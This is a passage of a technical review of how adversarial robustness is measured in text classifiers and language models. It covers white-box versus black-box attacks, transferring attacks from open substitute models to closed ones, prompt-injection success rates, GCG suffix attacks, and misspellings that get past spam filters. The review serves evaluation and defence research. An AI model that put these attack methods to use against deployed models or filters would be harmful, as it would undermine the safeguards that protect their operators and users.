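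In their 2019 survey, Wang and colleagues compared success rates from separate papers and concluded instead that white-box attacks are generally stronger.

| Dataset | White-box attacks | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 67.5%, 86.7%, 86.7%, 93.9% | 97% |
| DBPedia | 84.7%, 99.0% | 74.3% |

The attacks in the table targeted different networks and could make different kinds of edits. Where a paper had several results, the survey used a good one. The black-box attack ranked first on one dataset and last on the other, but the experiments differ too much for either ranking to be strong evidence of how much access to a model's internals helps an attacker.

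The 84.7% from Liang and colleagues' study is the model's average confidence in the chosen wrong category over 26 attacks, not a success rate. All 26 attacks succeeded. The survey also compares targeted with untargeted attacks on IMDB, but IMDB reviews have only two possible labels, so the two goals are the same.

### Five attacks on one classifier

A more recent comparison avoids some of these problems by running all the attacks on the same model. In *WADBERT*, Luo and Zhao (2026) built a classifier that labels website requests as harmless or malicious. They tested it with four black-box attacks and one white-box attack, A2T-MLM, which uses gradients to choose which words to change. The table shows success rates on two datasets, with the share of the text changed in brackets.

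| Attack | Access | CSIC2010 | SR-BH2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Black-box | 15.8% (7.1%) | 18.6% (2.0%) |
| BERT-Attack | Black-box | 16.6% (8.3%) | 26.5% (2.7%) |
| BAE-R | Black-box | 20.7% (8.3%) | 22.9% (2.5%) |
| CLARE | Black-box | 24.5% (36.8%) | 31.3% (28.5%) |
| A2T-MLM | White-box | 35.1% (10.8%) | 36.3% (4.4%) |

The white-box attack succeeded most often on both datasets, but the attacks differed in how they could change the text. TextFooler chose replacements from a list of similar words, while the others used a language model to find words that fit the context. CLARE could also insert and merge words, and it changed far more of the text than the other attacks.

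BAE-R and A2T-MLM are the most similar pair, since both replace words with others that fit the context. A2T-MLM was ahead by about 14 points on the first dataset and 13 on the second. It also changed more of the text, especially on the second dataset, which may explain part of its lead.

A2T-MLM also used fewer queries, an average of 7 on CSIC2010 compared with 19 for BAE-R. Luo and Zhao warn against comparing these numbers directly, because the counts exclude gradient calculations. The researchers also didn't establish that the altered requests were still valid, and a malicious request that no longer works may be correctly labelled "harmless".

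### What a fair comparison keeps the same

To measure the value of access to a model, a tester has to compare attacks that differ only in that access. The attacks need the same model, test items, set of allowed input changes, goal and computing budget.

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found that papers proposing a new search often also changed the permitted edits, so a higher success rate could come from a better search or from looser rules. They compared several black-box searches at a range of query budgets, holding the permitted edits constant. For long texts or limited time, they recommend the kind of search TextFooler uses. Otherwise they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate texts gradually moves towards the best ones found so far. The best attack therefore depends on the query budget, and a ranking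 at 100 queries may not hold at 10,000.

Query counts are a poor way to compare how much computation attacks use when only one of them uses gradients. A backward pass through a model takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, but it may not count as a query because it doesn't produce an answer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count arithmetic operations instead. They estimate that each step of one gradient-based attack, which tests 128 candidate texts and calculates a gradient, takes about 131 times as much computation as one forward pass. Counting each step as one query would greatly understate the computation the attack uses.

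Counting operations is useful for measuring how efficient a search is. It is less useful for judging the risk to a company's online model, because the number of queries matters more to an attacker there. Reporting both numbers lets readers use the one they need.

With equal budgets and the same rules, the best white-box attack can't be weaker than the best black-box one, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run the black-box attack.

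### Attacking a closed model through an open one

To use gradients against a model that a company offers only over the internet, outsiders can work on a substitute:

1. Find an open model that does the same task, or train one, for example on the closed model's answers.
2. Run a white-box attack on the substitute.
3. Send the altered texts to the closed model and see which of them also cause errors there.

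Attacks transfer between models because models trained on similar data often learn similar cues. If two film-review classifiers both rely heavily on "superb", disguising that word to fool one will probably fool the other. Liang and colleagues suggested using a substitute model to get around their own attack's need for confidence scores.

Attacks built against one model usually succeed less often against another, even when both do the same job. *DecisionRobust* measured this with about 10,000 altered texts, all made using one model's scores, for tasks ranging from spam detection to choosing software tools. At least one altered text caused an error on 69.7% of the items that this model had originally got right, compared with 38.9% to 51.9% for five other models. Counting only the texts that two separate language models could still answer correctly lowered the rates to 36.6% for the first model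 and 12.5% to 22.5% for the others.

Those texts came from a black-box search. For images, the same benchmark used gradients from three open models at once, but the resulting images still transferred weakly to many other models.

Targeted errors are harder to transfer between models, because two models may both get an altered text wrong but give different wrong answers. For instance, the universal trigger for "who" questions produced the attacker's chosen answer less than half as often on other models. Targeted errors are also rarer even before transfer. In *DecisionRobust*'s tests of inserted instructions, the rate for a chosen error was always below the rate for any error.

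An attacker can also train a network to imitate an existing attack rather than the victim model. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes DISTFLIP, a network trained to choose the same edits as HotFlip. It could alter new texts without gradients from the victim model. It worked well against a toxic-comment classifier and ran ten times faster than HotFlip.

If texts transferred from a substitute model fail to fool the closed model, the closed model may be robust, or the substitute may be too different from it. A tester inside the company can find out which by running the white-box attack on the closed model itself.

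### Choosing an attack for the question

An untargeted white-box attack that takes the model's defences into account is the best choice for estimating the worst case. The tester should also run black-box attacks, and count an item as failed if any attack succeeds. This usually gives a tighter upper bound on adversarial robustness than a black-box attack alone. Some defences of large language models that had held up in black-box tests failed almost completely when Chen and colleagues ran white-box attacks on them.

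An outsider may not be able to reproduce a failure found with a white-box attack. To estimate a realistic threat, a tester should give the attack the access and budget a real attacker would have. For a closed model, this means a limited number of queries, only the outputs the service returns, and adversarial texts developed on open models. If the model's parameters are public, anyone can calculate its gradients, so a white-box attack is realistic.

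Neither test measures how harmful the errors are. To measure this, the tester needs to decide which errors would do the most harm and run targeted attacks to produce them. With only two labels, the tester can get the same result by choosing which items to attack. A web filter's operator, for example, mainly worries about malicious requests that pass as harmless, and can measure how often this happens by attacking only malicious requests. The published success rates for Luo and Zhao's classifier don't separate these errors from false alarms.

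A low success rate for one chosen error can be falsely reassuring. In the translation study, forcing a particular word into a sentence was difficult, but someone who wants a harmless message to look like a threat might accept "attack", "kill", "bomb" or many other words, so the tester should count any of them as a success.

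## Checking that altered text still has the same answer

A test of altered text compares the model's new answer with the label of the original text. A mismatch counts as an error only if that label is still right for the altered text.

*DecisionRobust* gives an example of a valid one-letter edit. The attack changed "this was god awful" in a film review to "this was god aiful". Readers can still tell that the review is negative, but the model under attack, Jev, changed its answer to positive. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an invalid example. BERT-Attack replaced "love" with "hate" in a positive review that began "I love the way that it took chances". The model then classified the review as negative, which was a reasonable answer for the altered text, but the attack still counted as a success.

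An edit can also leave a text with no clear answer. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and it is hard to say whether the new phrase is praise.

Attacks produce invalid texts more often than random corruptions do, because they keep only edits that change the model's answer, and changing the text's meaning is an easy way to do that. Suppose 100 of 1,000 edits change the correct answer, and a good model changes its answer correctly on all 100. If it also fails on 5% of the other 900, the attack records 145 successes, but 100 of them (69%) are invalid. If a weaker model also gets those 100 right but fails on 30% of the 900, only 27% of the successes are invalid, so the check matters more for better models. Adversarial GLUE's filters rejected about 90% of successful edits, whereas Brittlebench's judge found that 99.8%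 of sampled questions with typos and similar changes kept the information needed to answer them.

### What automatic checks miss

**Edit distance** is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Changing "bearable" to "unbearable" takes only two edits but reverses the meaning, while changing "excellent" to "superb" takes eight and hardly affects it. A limit on edit distance therefore works better for typos than for synonym swaps.

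**Embedding similarity** compares the embeddings of two words or sentences, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. An attack accepts an edit if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this check on news stories that TextFooler had attacked. They counted a synonym as valid only if it fitted the sense of the original word. For example, a dictionary lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". The table gives a score for how well word similarity separated fitting synonyms from other swaps, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better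 than chance.

| Swap to tell apart from a fitting synonym | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.98 |
| Random common word | 0.90 |
| Synonym for a different sense | 0.63 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.43 |

The word embeddings did well on antonyms because they were designed to push antonyms apart. Sentence embeddings did much worse, giving about the same similarity when words were replaced with antonyms as when they were replaced with synonyms. Even with ten random common words in a story, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. An attacker can also target the check itself, as *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) does by searching for altered sentences that score high on similarity even though their meaning has changed.

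Unsuitable replacements are common enough for these gaps to matter. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps made by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary. Only 20% fitted the sense of the original word, and 75% belonged to a different sense. These figures are approximate because a program identified the senses. A replacement with the wrong sense doesn't always change the correct label. For example, "I highly urge it" is odd but still sounds positive.

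**Grammar checkers** miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct news texts and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to the wrong form. LanguageTool, a free checker, found an average of 0.97 errors per text. A text can also stay grammatical when its answer changes, as in "I hate the way that it took chances". In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 34.7% of texts gained grammatical errors when people chose the word swaps, compared with 56.5% for TextFooler.

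**Language-model judges** can assess meaning more directly. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a small Gemini model judged whether altered texts still meant the same, and two people judged 150 of the same examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was especially high.

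Judges can be much less accurate on text affected by an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared them with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that they were only slightly better than chance at recognising harmful replies. Recognising harm is a different task from deciding whether a film review is still positive, but the result suggests that judges that are accurate on ordinary text may not be accurate on text affected by an attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models and found no consistently robust model family. In one example, a tiny edit raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.

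### Asking people

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label film and business reviews, some altered by nine word-swapping attacks. People gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label. They also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the edits account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement.

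People gave the original label to 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews, and to 71.1% of those altered by BERT-Attack. For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, so people probably couldn't tell what many of those reviews meant, or thought they meant the opposite.

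Other studies have reported much worse results. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 study, annotators accepted only 20% to 31.5% of the texts from three kinds of attack. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning.

The two studies tested different attacks and also asked people different questions. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for the label of a whole review, while Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word swaps and then combined the results with a probability calculation. If each swap has a 60% chance of keeping the meaning, a text with five independent swaps has only an 8% chance of keeping its meaning entirely. A reader might still recognise a text that has lost some of its meaning as a negative review.

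An edit can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

### Published attacks under stricter limits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues re-examined two attacks that supposedly preserved meaning and grammar. They ran TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews, and GeneticAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm, against an older network on one of those sets. They then asked people to rate how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

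The minimum acceptable average was 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. LanguageTool found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of the texts TextFooler altered and 32% of those GeneticAttack altered. People shown a mix of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches like TextFooler but under stricter limits. They used people's ratings to raise the minimum similarity for swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and to set the minimum for sentences at 0.98. They also rejected any edit that added an error LanguageTool could detect. The table shows success rates against BERT and the effect of removing one limit at a time.

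| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word limit | No sentence limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The attack success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, mostly because of the word limit. The grammar check made almost no difference. People's average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets, and their accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%.

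Different limits had also made an earlier comparison of TextFooler and GeneticAttack misleading. TextFooler had the higher reported success rate, but it allowed less similar words. When both searches followed the same rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the looser limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

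Some of TFAdjusted's remaining successes are real model errors. In one, BERT changed its label from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films". Chiang and Lee found that many of TFAdjusted's edits were wrong verb forms of the kind LanguageTool misses, and counted such texts as invalid. But a wrong verb ending rarely changes whether a review is positive, so these texts can still be valid tests of a sentiment classifier.

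### DecisionRobust

Jev is a decision model, which takes an instruction and some text and returns a choice, a yes-or-no probability or a score instead of a written reply. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) attacked Jev with 10,093 altered texts made from 1,332 samples. Eight attacks edited letters, words or whole sentences, and another method changed sensor readings in driving and robot-arm tasks.

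Two outside models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then answered the altered questions without seeing the recorded answers. An altered question passed only if both models gave the recorded answer. The five other models in the table got the same altered questions. A sample counts as a failure if any of its altered versions causes an error. The second column counts only versions that passed the check.

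| Model | Any altered text | Only texts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (attacked directly) | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

The check removed nearly half of the apparent failures on Jev and about three-quarters of those on AutoTrust. Bosun looked the most robust of the five other models before the check and the least robust after it, although each model's rate covers only the samples it originally answered correctly.

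The check also changed the ranking of attacks. On a task about whether a robot arm was holding an object securely, TextFooler caused errors on 80.8% of samples before the check and 3.8% after it. The rate for DeepWordBug, which changes letters, fell from 48.7% to 33.3%. TextFooler replaces whole words, which can change the facts in the notes, whereas a misspelled word is usually still recognisable.

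To test whether the failures were ordinary variation in Jev's answers, Lan and colleagues also sent each unaltered request eight times. This produced an error on at most 4.2% of samples in 15 of the 16 task groups, and 10% in the other. They also tried four ordinary paraphrases of each request. In every group, the combined attacks caused more errors that survived the check than the paraphrases did.

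For the final test set, GPT-5 compared the original and altered texts for changes in facts or intent, and a person made the final decision on each. All 30 models tested were less accurate on the 141 altered texts that remained. The accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions service, which had played no part in the selection, fell from 91.4% to 77.9%. The researchers favoured texts that had fooled several models, so this drop doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

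They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker adds an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The original text stays in place, so they didn't run the same check on these additions. At least one addition caused an error of any kind on 54.4% of Jev's samples and the attacker's chosen error on 49.6%. Across the six models, the rates ranged from 22.5% to 86.3% for any error and from 18.3% to 82.5% for the chosen one. The two rates differed most on tasks that asked for a score, where a model could easily give a wrong score other than the one the attacker wanted.

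### When a filter is too strict

A filter can also discard real failures. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that security research should start from what real attackers want. A spammer needs readers to understand an offer, but the text can be ungrammatical and visibly altered. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about pirated documents, whose readers may know that someone has altered the text and not care.

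Fluency does matter when the text has to deceive a person. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a phishing email, which fails if its wording makes the reader suspicious. Their participants identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. A tester therefore needs to decide whether the attack must look natural, but the recorded answer must be right either way.

Filters for naturalness can reject altered text that keeps its answer and accept text that doesn't. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, trained a detector to recognise altered text and limited attacks to texts it accepted. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell from 78.3% to 2.8% against BERT on film-review sentences. One sentence praised a film for closely matching "the spirit of a man and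 his work". The detector gave a version with "moviMe" and "sptrit" a 99.2% probability of being altered, although it was easy to read. It gave only 0.4% to "There's rarely a film of a man and his job", which had lost the praise. The drop to 2.8% is therefore weak evidence that BERT can cope with typos.

TFAdjusted's limits may also have excluded real failures. They cut the success rate on film-review sentences from 86.6% to 10.6%, but in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people gave most of TextFooler's texts their original label. The two studies used different victim models and samples, so they can't be combined into a corrected success rate, but they suggest that BERT was wrong on many of the excluded texts.

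A language-model judge may also share the weaknesses of the model under test. If a misspelling causes both to answer incorrectly, the check rejects the text that exposed the weakness. Requiring two judges to answer correctly rejects even more valid texts. If each independently gets a tenth of them wrong, both are right on only 81%. Judges can also wrongly accept a damaged text because they memorized the original from a public benchmark. For these altered texts, 69.7% is therefore an upper bound on Jev's real failure rate, but 36.6% isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

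Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper suggests measuring robustness at several levels of change instead of setting a single cut-off. Lightly altered texts are more likely to be valid, so they get more weight. If θ₁ is the score on the most heavily altered texts and later scores are for lighter changes, the running score starts at V₁ = θ₁ and continues as:

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

With β = 0.5 and scores of 40, 60 and 80, the running score goes from 40 to 50 to 65, compared with a plain average of 60. The paper says that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily altered texts, but in this formula it puts less. The method keeps readable typos that a similarity filter might reject. However, a small change can still reverse a text's meaning, so the method doesn't replace checking the answers.

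### Are small edits the right test for language?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that testing small edits, an approach that researchers borrowed from image recognition, fits language badly for three reasons:

- Most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. A proof that covers all of them can fail because of a point that no text could produce.
- Word swaps cover very little of what people can say. A model that handles "the film was nice" as well as "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".
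- Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can have similar embeddings, so training a model to ignore small differences may teach it to ignore ones that matter.

They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new texts from an original, and the correct answer may change. A model is robust to the rule when its average performance on the new texts is at least p − τ, where p is its performance on the original task and τ is a small tolerance. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the model must average at least 0.85 on negated sentences.

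They tested whether training networks to be robust to small edits helps with this. They trained two kinds of small network on film reviews, with and without interval bounds, the technique that Jia and colleagues used for their proofs. The table shows average accuracy over 20 networks. The bounds columns give results for two sizes of permitted change, the smaller first.

| Test | Dense network | Dense, with bounds | Convolutional network | Convolutional, with bounds |
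|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40.3% | 38.5%, 42.5% | 37.5% | 49.5%, 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | 47.1% | 29.2%, 28.2% | 47.6% | 54.0%, 44.9% |
| Sarcasm | 51.4% | 43.3%, 44.1% | 48.0% | 63.5%, 16.5% |

Training with bounds usually didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The convolutional networks improved on negation, but only to about the level of guessing. They scored 63.5% on sarcasm, but with a spread of about 40 points between networks, so this is weak evidence that the training helped. BERT did much better without any robustness training, scoring 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that this was mainly because it was pretrained on large amounts of text.

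The experiment is good evidence that resistance to small edits doesn't give a small network an understanding of negation. Small edits still matter, though. The first objection applies to proofs over embeddings, not to attacks like TextFooler that search through real words. Someone trying to get past a spam or hate-speech filter can also misspell words or replace letters with lookalikes, and Chen and colleagues' 2023 framework includes both tricks among the changes that malicious users make.

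Small-edit robustness is also easier to measure than semantic robustness. A tester can list the permitted swaps, search them and sometimes prove that none changes the model's answer. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define semantic robustness using an ideal judge that always gives the right answer and rejects texts that don't fit the task. In practice, they used templates with fixed labels. One template can produce "This horror movie is not extremely boring" with a positive label. Many readers would disagree with that label, so these tests need human checks too.

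## Whether results at one level predict results at another

Running every kind of test on every model is expensive, so testers would like to predict the results of some tests from others. How well this works depends on whether they want to predict a model's accuracy on altered text, its drop from standard accuracy, or its rank among other models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 90% | 80% |
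| Light typos | 81% | 77% |
| Heavy typos | 66% | 70% |

With light typos, model A is still 4 points more accurate than model B, although A lost 9 points and B lost only 3. With heavy typos, B is more accurate. Someone choosing a model for a chat service should compare accuracy on text like the users' own. That comparison favours A if the typos are light. The drop in accuracy is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add a spelling corrector.

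Accuracy on altered text nearly always correlates with standard accuracy when the models vary widely in skill. If twenty models range from 40% to 95% accuracy on clean text and typos lower each model's accuracy by a random amount between 0 and 10 points, the best models on clean text will mostly be the best on text with typos too, even though the drops are unrelated to skill. The strong correlation between accuracy and robustness in HELM is therefore weak evidence that accurate models are less sensitive to typos.

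### From standard accuracy to typos

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested how well 41 publicly downloadable models, with up to 9 billion parameters, could identify what a user wants, such as to set an alarm, from a short request. Its robustness test added random typos to 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible intents to choose from.

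| Model | Unaltered | Share of score lost to typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9% | 38.4% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest standard accuracy on this dataset, but its accuracy loss was almost nine times that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper describes the losses as percentage points, which can't be right, because each of the 500 requests is worth 0.2 points and no whole number of requests gives a drop of 1.3 or 11.7. The last column of the table treats the losses as percentages of each model's original score, because all four then match whole numbers of requests (42, 22, 4 and 67).

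On this reading, Qwen2 still gets slightly more of the misspelled requests right. If the losses were percentage points, Qwen2.5 would be ahead by 61.1% to 60.1%. Either way, typos remove most or all of Qwen2's 9.4-point lead, and the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5 for text with many typos because its loss is small, but it is only about as accurate as Qwen2 on such text.

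The study used only one random set of typos, so the size of each loss is uncertain. The 20-token output limit set for all the models may also have contributed to the DeepSeek model's large loss. A smaller DeepSeek model scored zero because its reasoning used up all 20 tokens.

The other changes had little effect on the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text. Swapping neighbouring words lowered their scores by 2.2% on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Lowercasing the text did not change any of their scores, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case.

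Standard accuracy on one dataset doesn't always predict standard accuracy on another, either. BLOOM-7B got 25.0% on the voice-assistant requests and 91.4% on SNIPS, a similar task with only seven intents.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included stronger models. They added one keyboard typo to each of 10% of the words and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and school maths. The last column of the table uses Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's measure of above-chance performance. Guessing would score about 31% on average across these benchmarks.

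| Model | Unaltered | With slips | Drop | Above-chance performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 9.3 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 14.7 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 8.0 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 13.7 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 12.4 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 14.6 | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 11.2 | 59% |

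Typos barely change the ranking by accuracy, and only GPT-5.4 with reasoning and GPT-4o trade places. The ranking by drop is quite different, and Mistral, the weakest model, has the third-smallest drop. But Mistral started with less above-chance performance, and it keeps the smallest share of any model. The two models with the lowest standard accuracy keep smaller shares than the rest. Standard accuracy barely predicts the differences among the top four, which score similarly on clean text but keep between 75% and 86% of their above-chance performance.

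Rankings are more likely to change when models have similar standard accuracy, and in Brittlebench a single kind of corruption often changed the rankings. Standard accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to rule out weak models, but not to choose among good ones.

### More than 20 models, four kinds of test

Gupta and colleagues made the broadest comparison of different robustness tests, although the models they used are now several generations old. They trained 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters on specific tasks, and tested several newer ones using only prompts.

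Gupta and colleagues first examined how models perform on text from new sources. From 177 papers, they collected 101 combinations of training and test data that researchers had used to study robustness. In 14 of these, at least one model scored above 90% on its ordinary test set and lost no more than three points on the new source. They concluded that these 14 combinations no longer reveal much about robustness.

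Next, they looked at test sets designed to be difficult, considering only models that scored at least 85% on the task's ordinary test. The table shows the best score any of these models achieved and how far it was below the same model's ordinary score.

| Test set | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, edited to reverse the sentiment | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| HANS, all the words shared | 98.9 | −6.8 |
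| HANS, hypothesis copied from part of the premise | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| SQuAD with Jia and Liang's added sentences | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| PAWS (question pairs with similar words but often different meanings) | 50.9 | 42.2 |

Results differed sharply between two parts of the HANS test set. Models had largely stopped predicting that a premise implies a hypothesis just because the two share words, but they still often made that mistake when the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise.

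The third kind of test was CheckLists, collections of simple tests that each cover one skill, such as handling negation, synonyms or typos. A model that identifies duplicate questions, for example, should recognise that replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change a question's meaning. All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test for this task, but their CheckList scores went as low as 51%. None scored above 95% on even half of the 53 tests. Larger models usually did better, but on several tests, accuracy fell by ten points from one model size to the next size up.

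Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, which had already seen training data for nearly all of the tasks, on contrast sets. On film reviews and the reading test Quoref, it got many more complete sets right than the models Gardner and colleagues had tested in 2020. On BoolQ and DROP, its standard test scores were higher than those of the older models, but its scores on complete sets had not improved to match.

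### A corrected attack success rate

Gupta and colleagues also argued that papers had exaggerated the success of attacks. The usual attack success rate counts every altered text that changes a correct answer. They counted a success only if the text's true answer stayed the same and a separate detector failed to recognise the text as altered:

corrected rate = (altered texts that fool the model, keep their true answer and pass the detector) / (items the model originally got right)

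Suppose a model gets 100 items right and an attack changes its answer on 90 of them. If the true answer has also changed for 36 of the altered texts, only 54 of the attacks are valid. If the detector catches 44 of those, 10 remain, so the corrected attack success rate is 10% instead of 90%.

Their detector was a BERT model trained on texts altered by TextFooler. GPT-4 judged whether the true answer had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell by 51.5 points on MNLI, the smallest decline of the five attacks there, and by 20.3 points on AG News.

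Both parts of the correction mattered. Three of the five attacks changed the true answer of about 40% of the MNLI items, and a fourth, BAE, changed even more. The detector also caught many valid attacks, including ones from programs it had not seen in training, but it missed more of BAE's. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of unaltered items in MNLI and 0.8% in AG News.

The 6% rate measures GPT-2 XL and the detector together, against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL itself was robust. TextFooler was also the easiest attack to catch, because the detector was trained on its output. An attacker who searched for texts that fooled both systems would probably succeed more often. Reporting the correction for changed answers separately from the detector's effect makes the model's own robustness clearer.

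### From typos to attacks

A model that does badly on random typos will do at least as badly against an attacker who can choose from the same typos. If a model does well on random typos, we learn much less about how it will do against that attacker.

Training experiments show this too. Ebrahimi and colleagues' French translation system learned to cope with random edits but still did badly on guided ones.

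Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found a similar pattern with text added to the end of a prompt. One attack added ten random tokens and tried new ones until the model failed. A stronger attack, GCG, started with arbitrary tokens and used gradients to improve them one at a time. Training small models to resist the random tokens lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, but the same training helped larger models less.

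Training on the stronger attack was more useful. Models trained to resist GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients, but none reliably resisted GCG when its tokens were at the start of the prompt instead of the end.

Resistance to typos may also be a poor predictor of resistance to dataset-specific attacks. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested decision models like Jev. For the typo test, he misspelled 20% of the longer content words in 450 texts, leaving words like "not" unchanged. The texts were inference items, including some from HANS, and invented notes about emergency patients. The HANS column covers 86 of the hardest items, which test errors such as inferring "The lawyer shouted" from "If the lawyer shouted, the judge left". The last column shows the share of 150 prompt injections that each model recognised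 as attacks.

| Model | Parameters | Answers changed by typos | Hard HANS items right | Injections recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 7.8% | 16.3% | 61.3% |
| Tev1 | 0.8 billion | 16.0% | 20.9% | 10.7% |
| d1 | 3 billion | 13.6% | 88.4% | 56.7% |
| Tev1 | 4 billion | 8.0% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| Nimble | 9 billion | 6.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Clef-Flash | 9 billion | 10.4% | 95.3% | 82.0% |

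Laya was one of the most stable models under typos but the worst on HANS. Clef-Flash was the best on HANS but only fourth of the six on typos. This is partly because the typo results count changed answers, which measure stability rather than accuracy, and Laya labeled 76% of HANS items "implied". But the smaller Tev1 also favored "implied", and typos changed 28% of its answers on HANS.

Results can differ just as much between two kinds of attack. In *DecisionRobust*, one model made errors on 11.4% of items under edits and 55.3% under injected instructions. A tester who needs to know how a model performs under a particular attack therefore has to run that attack.

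### Does a larger model help with corruptions?

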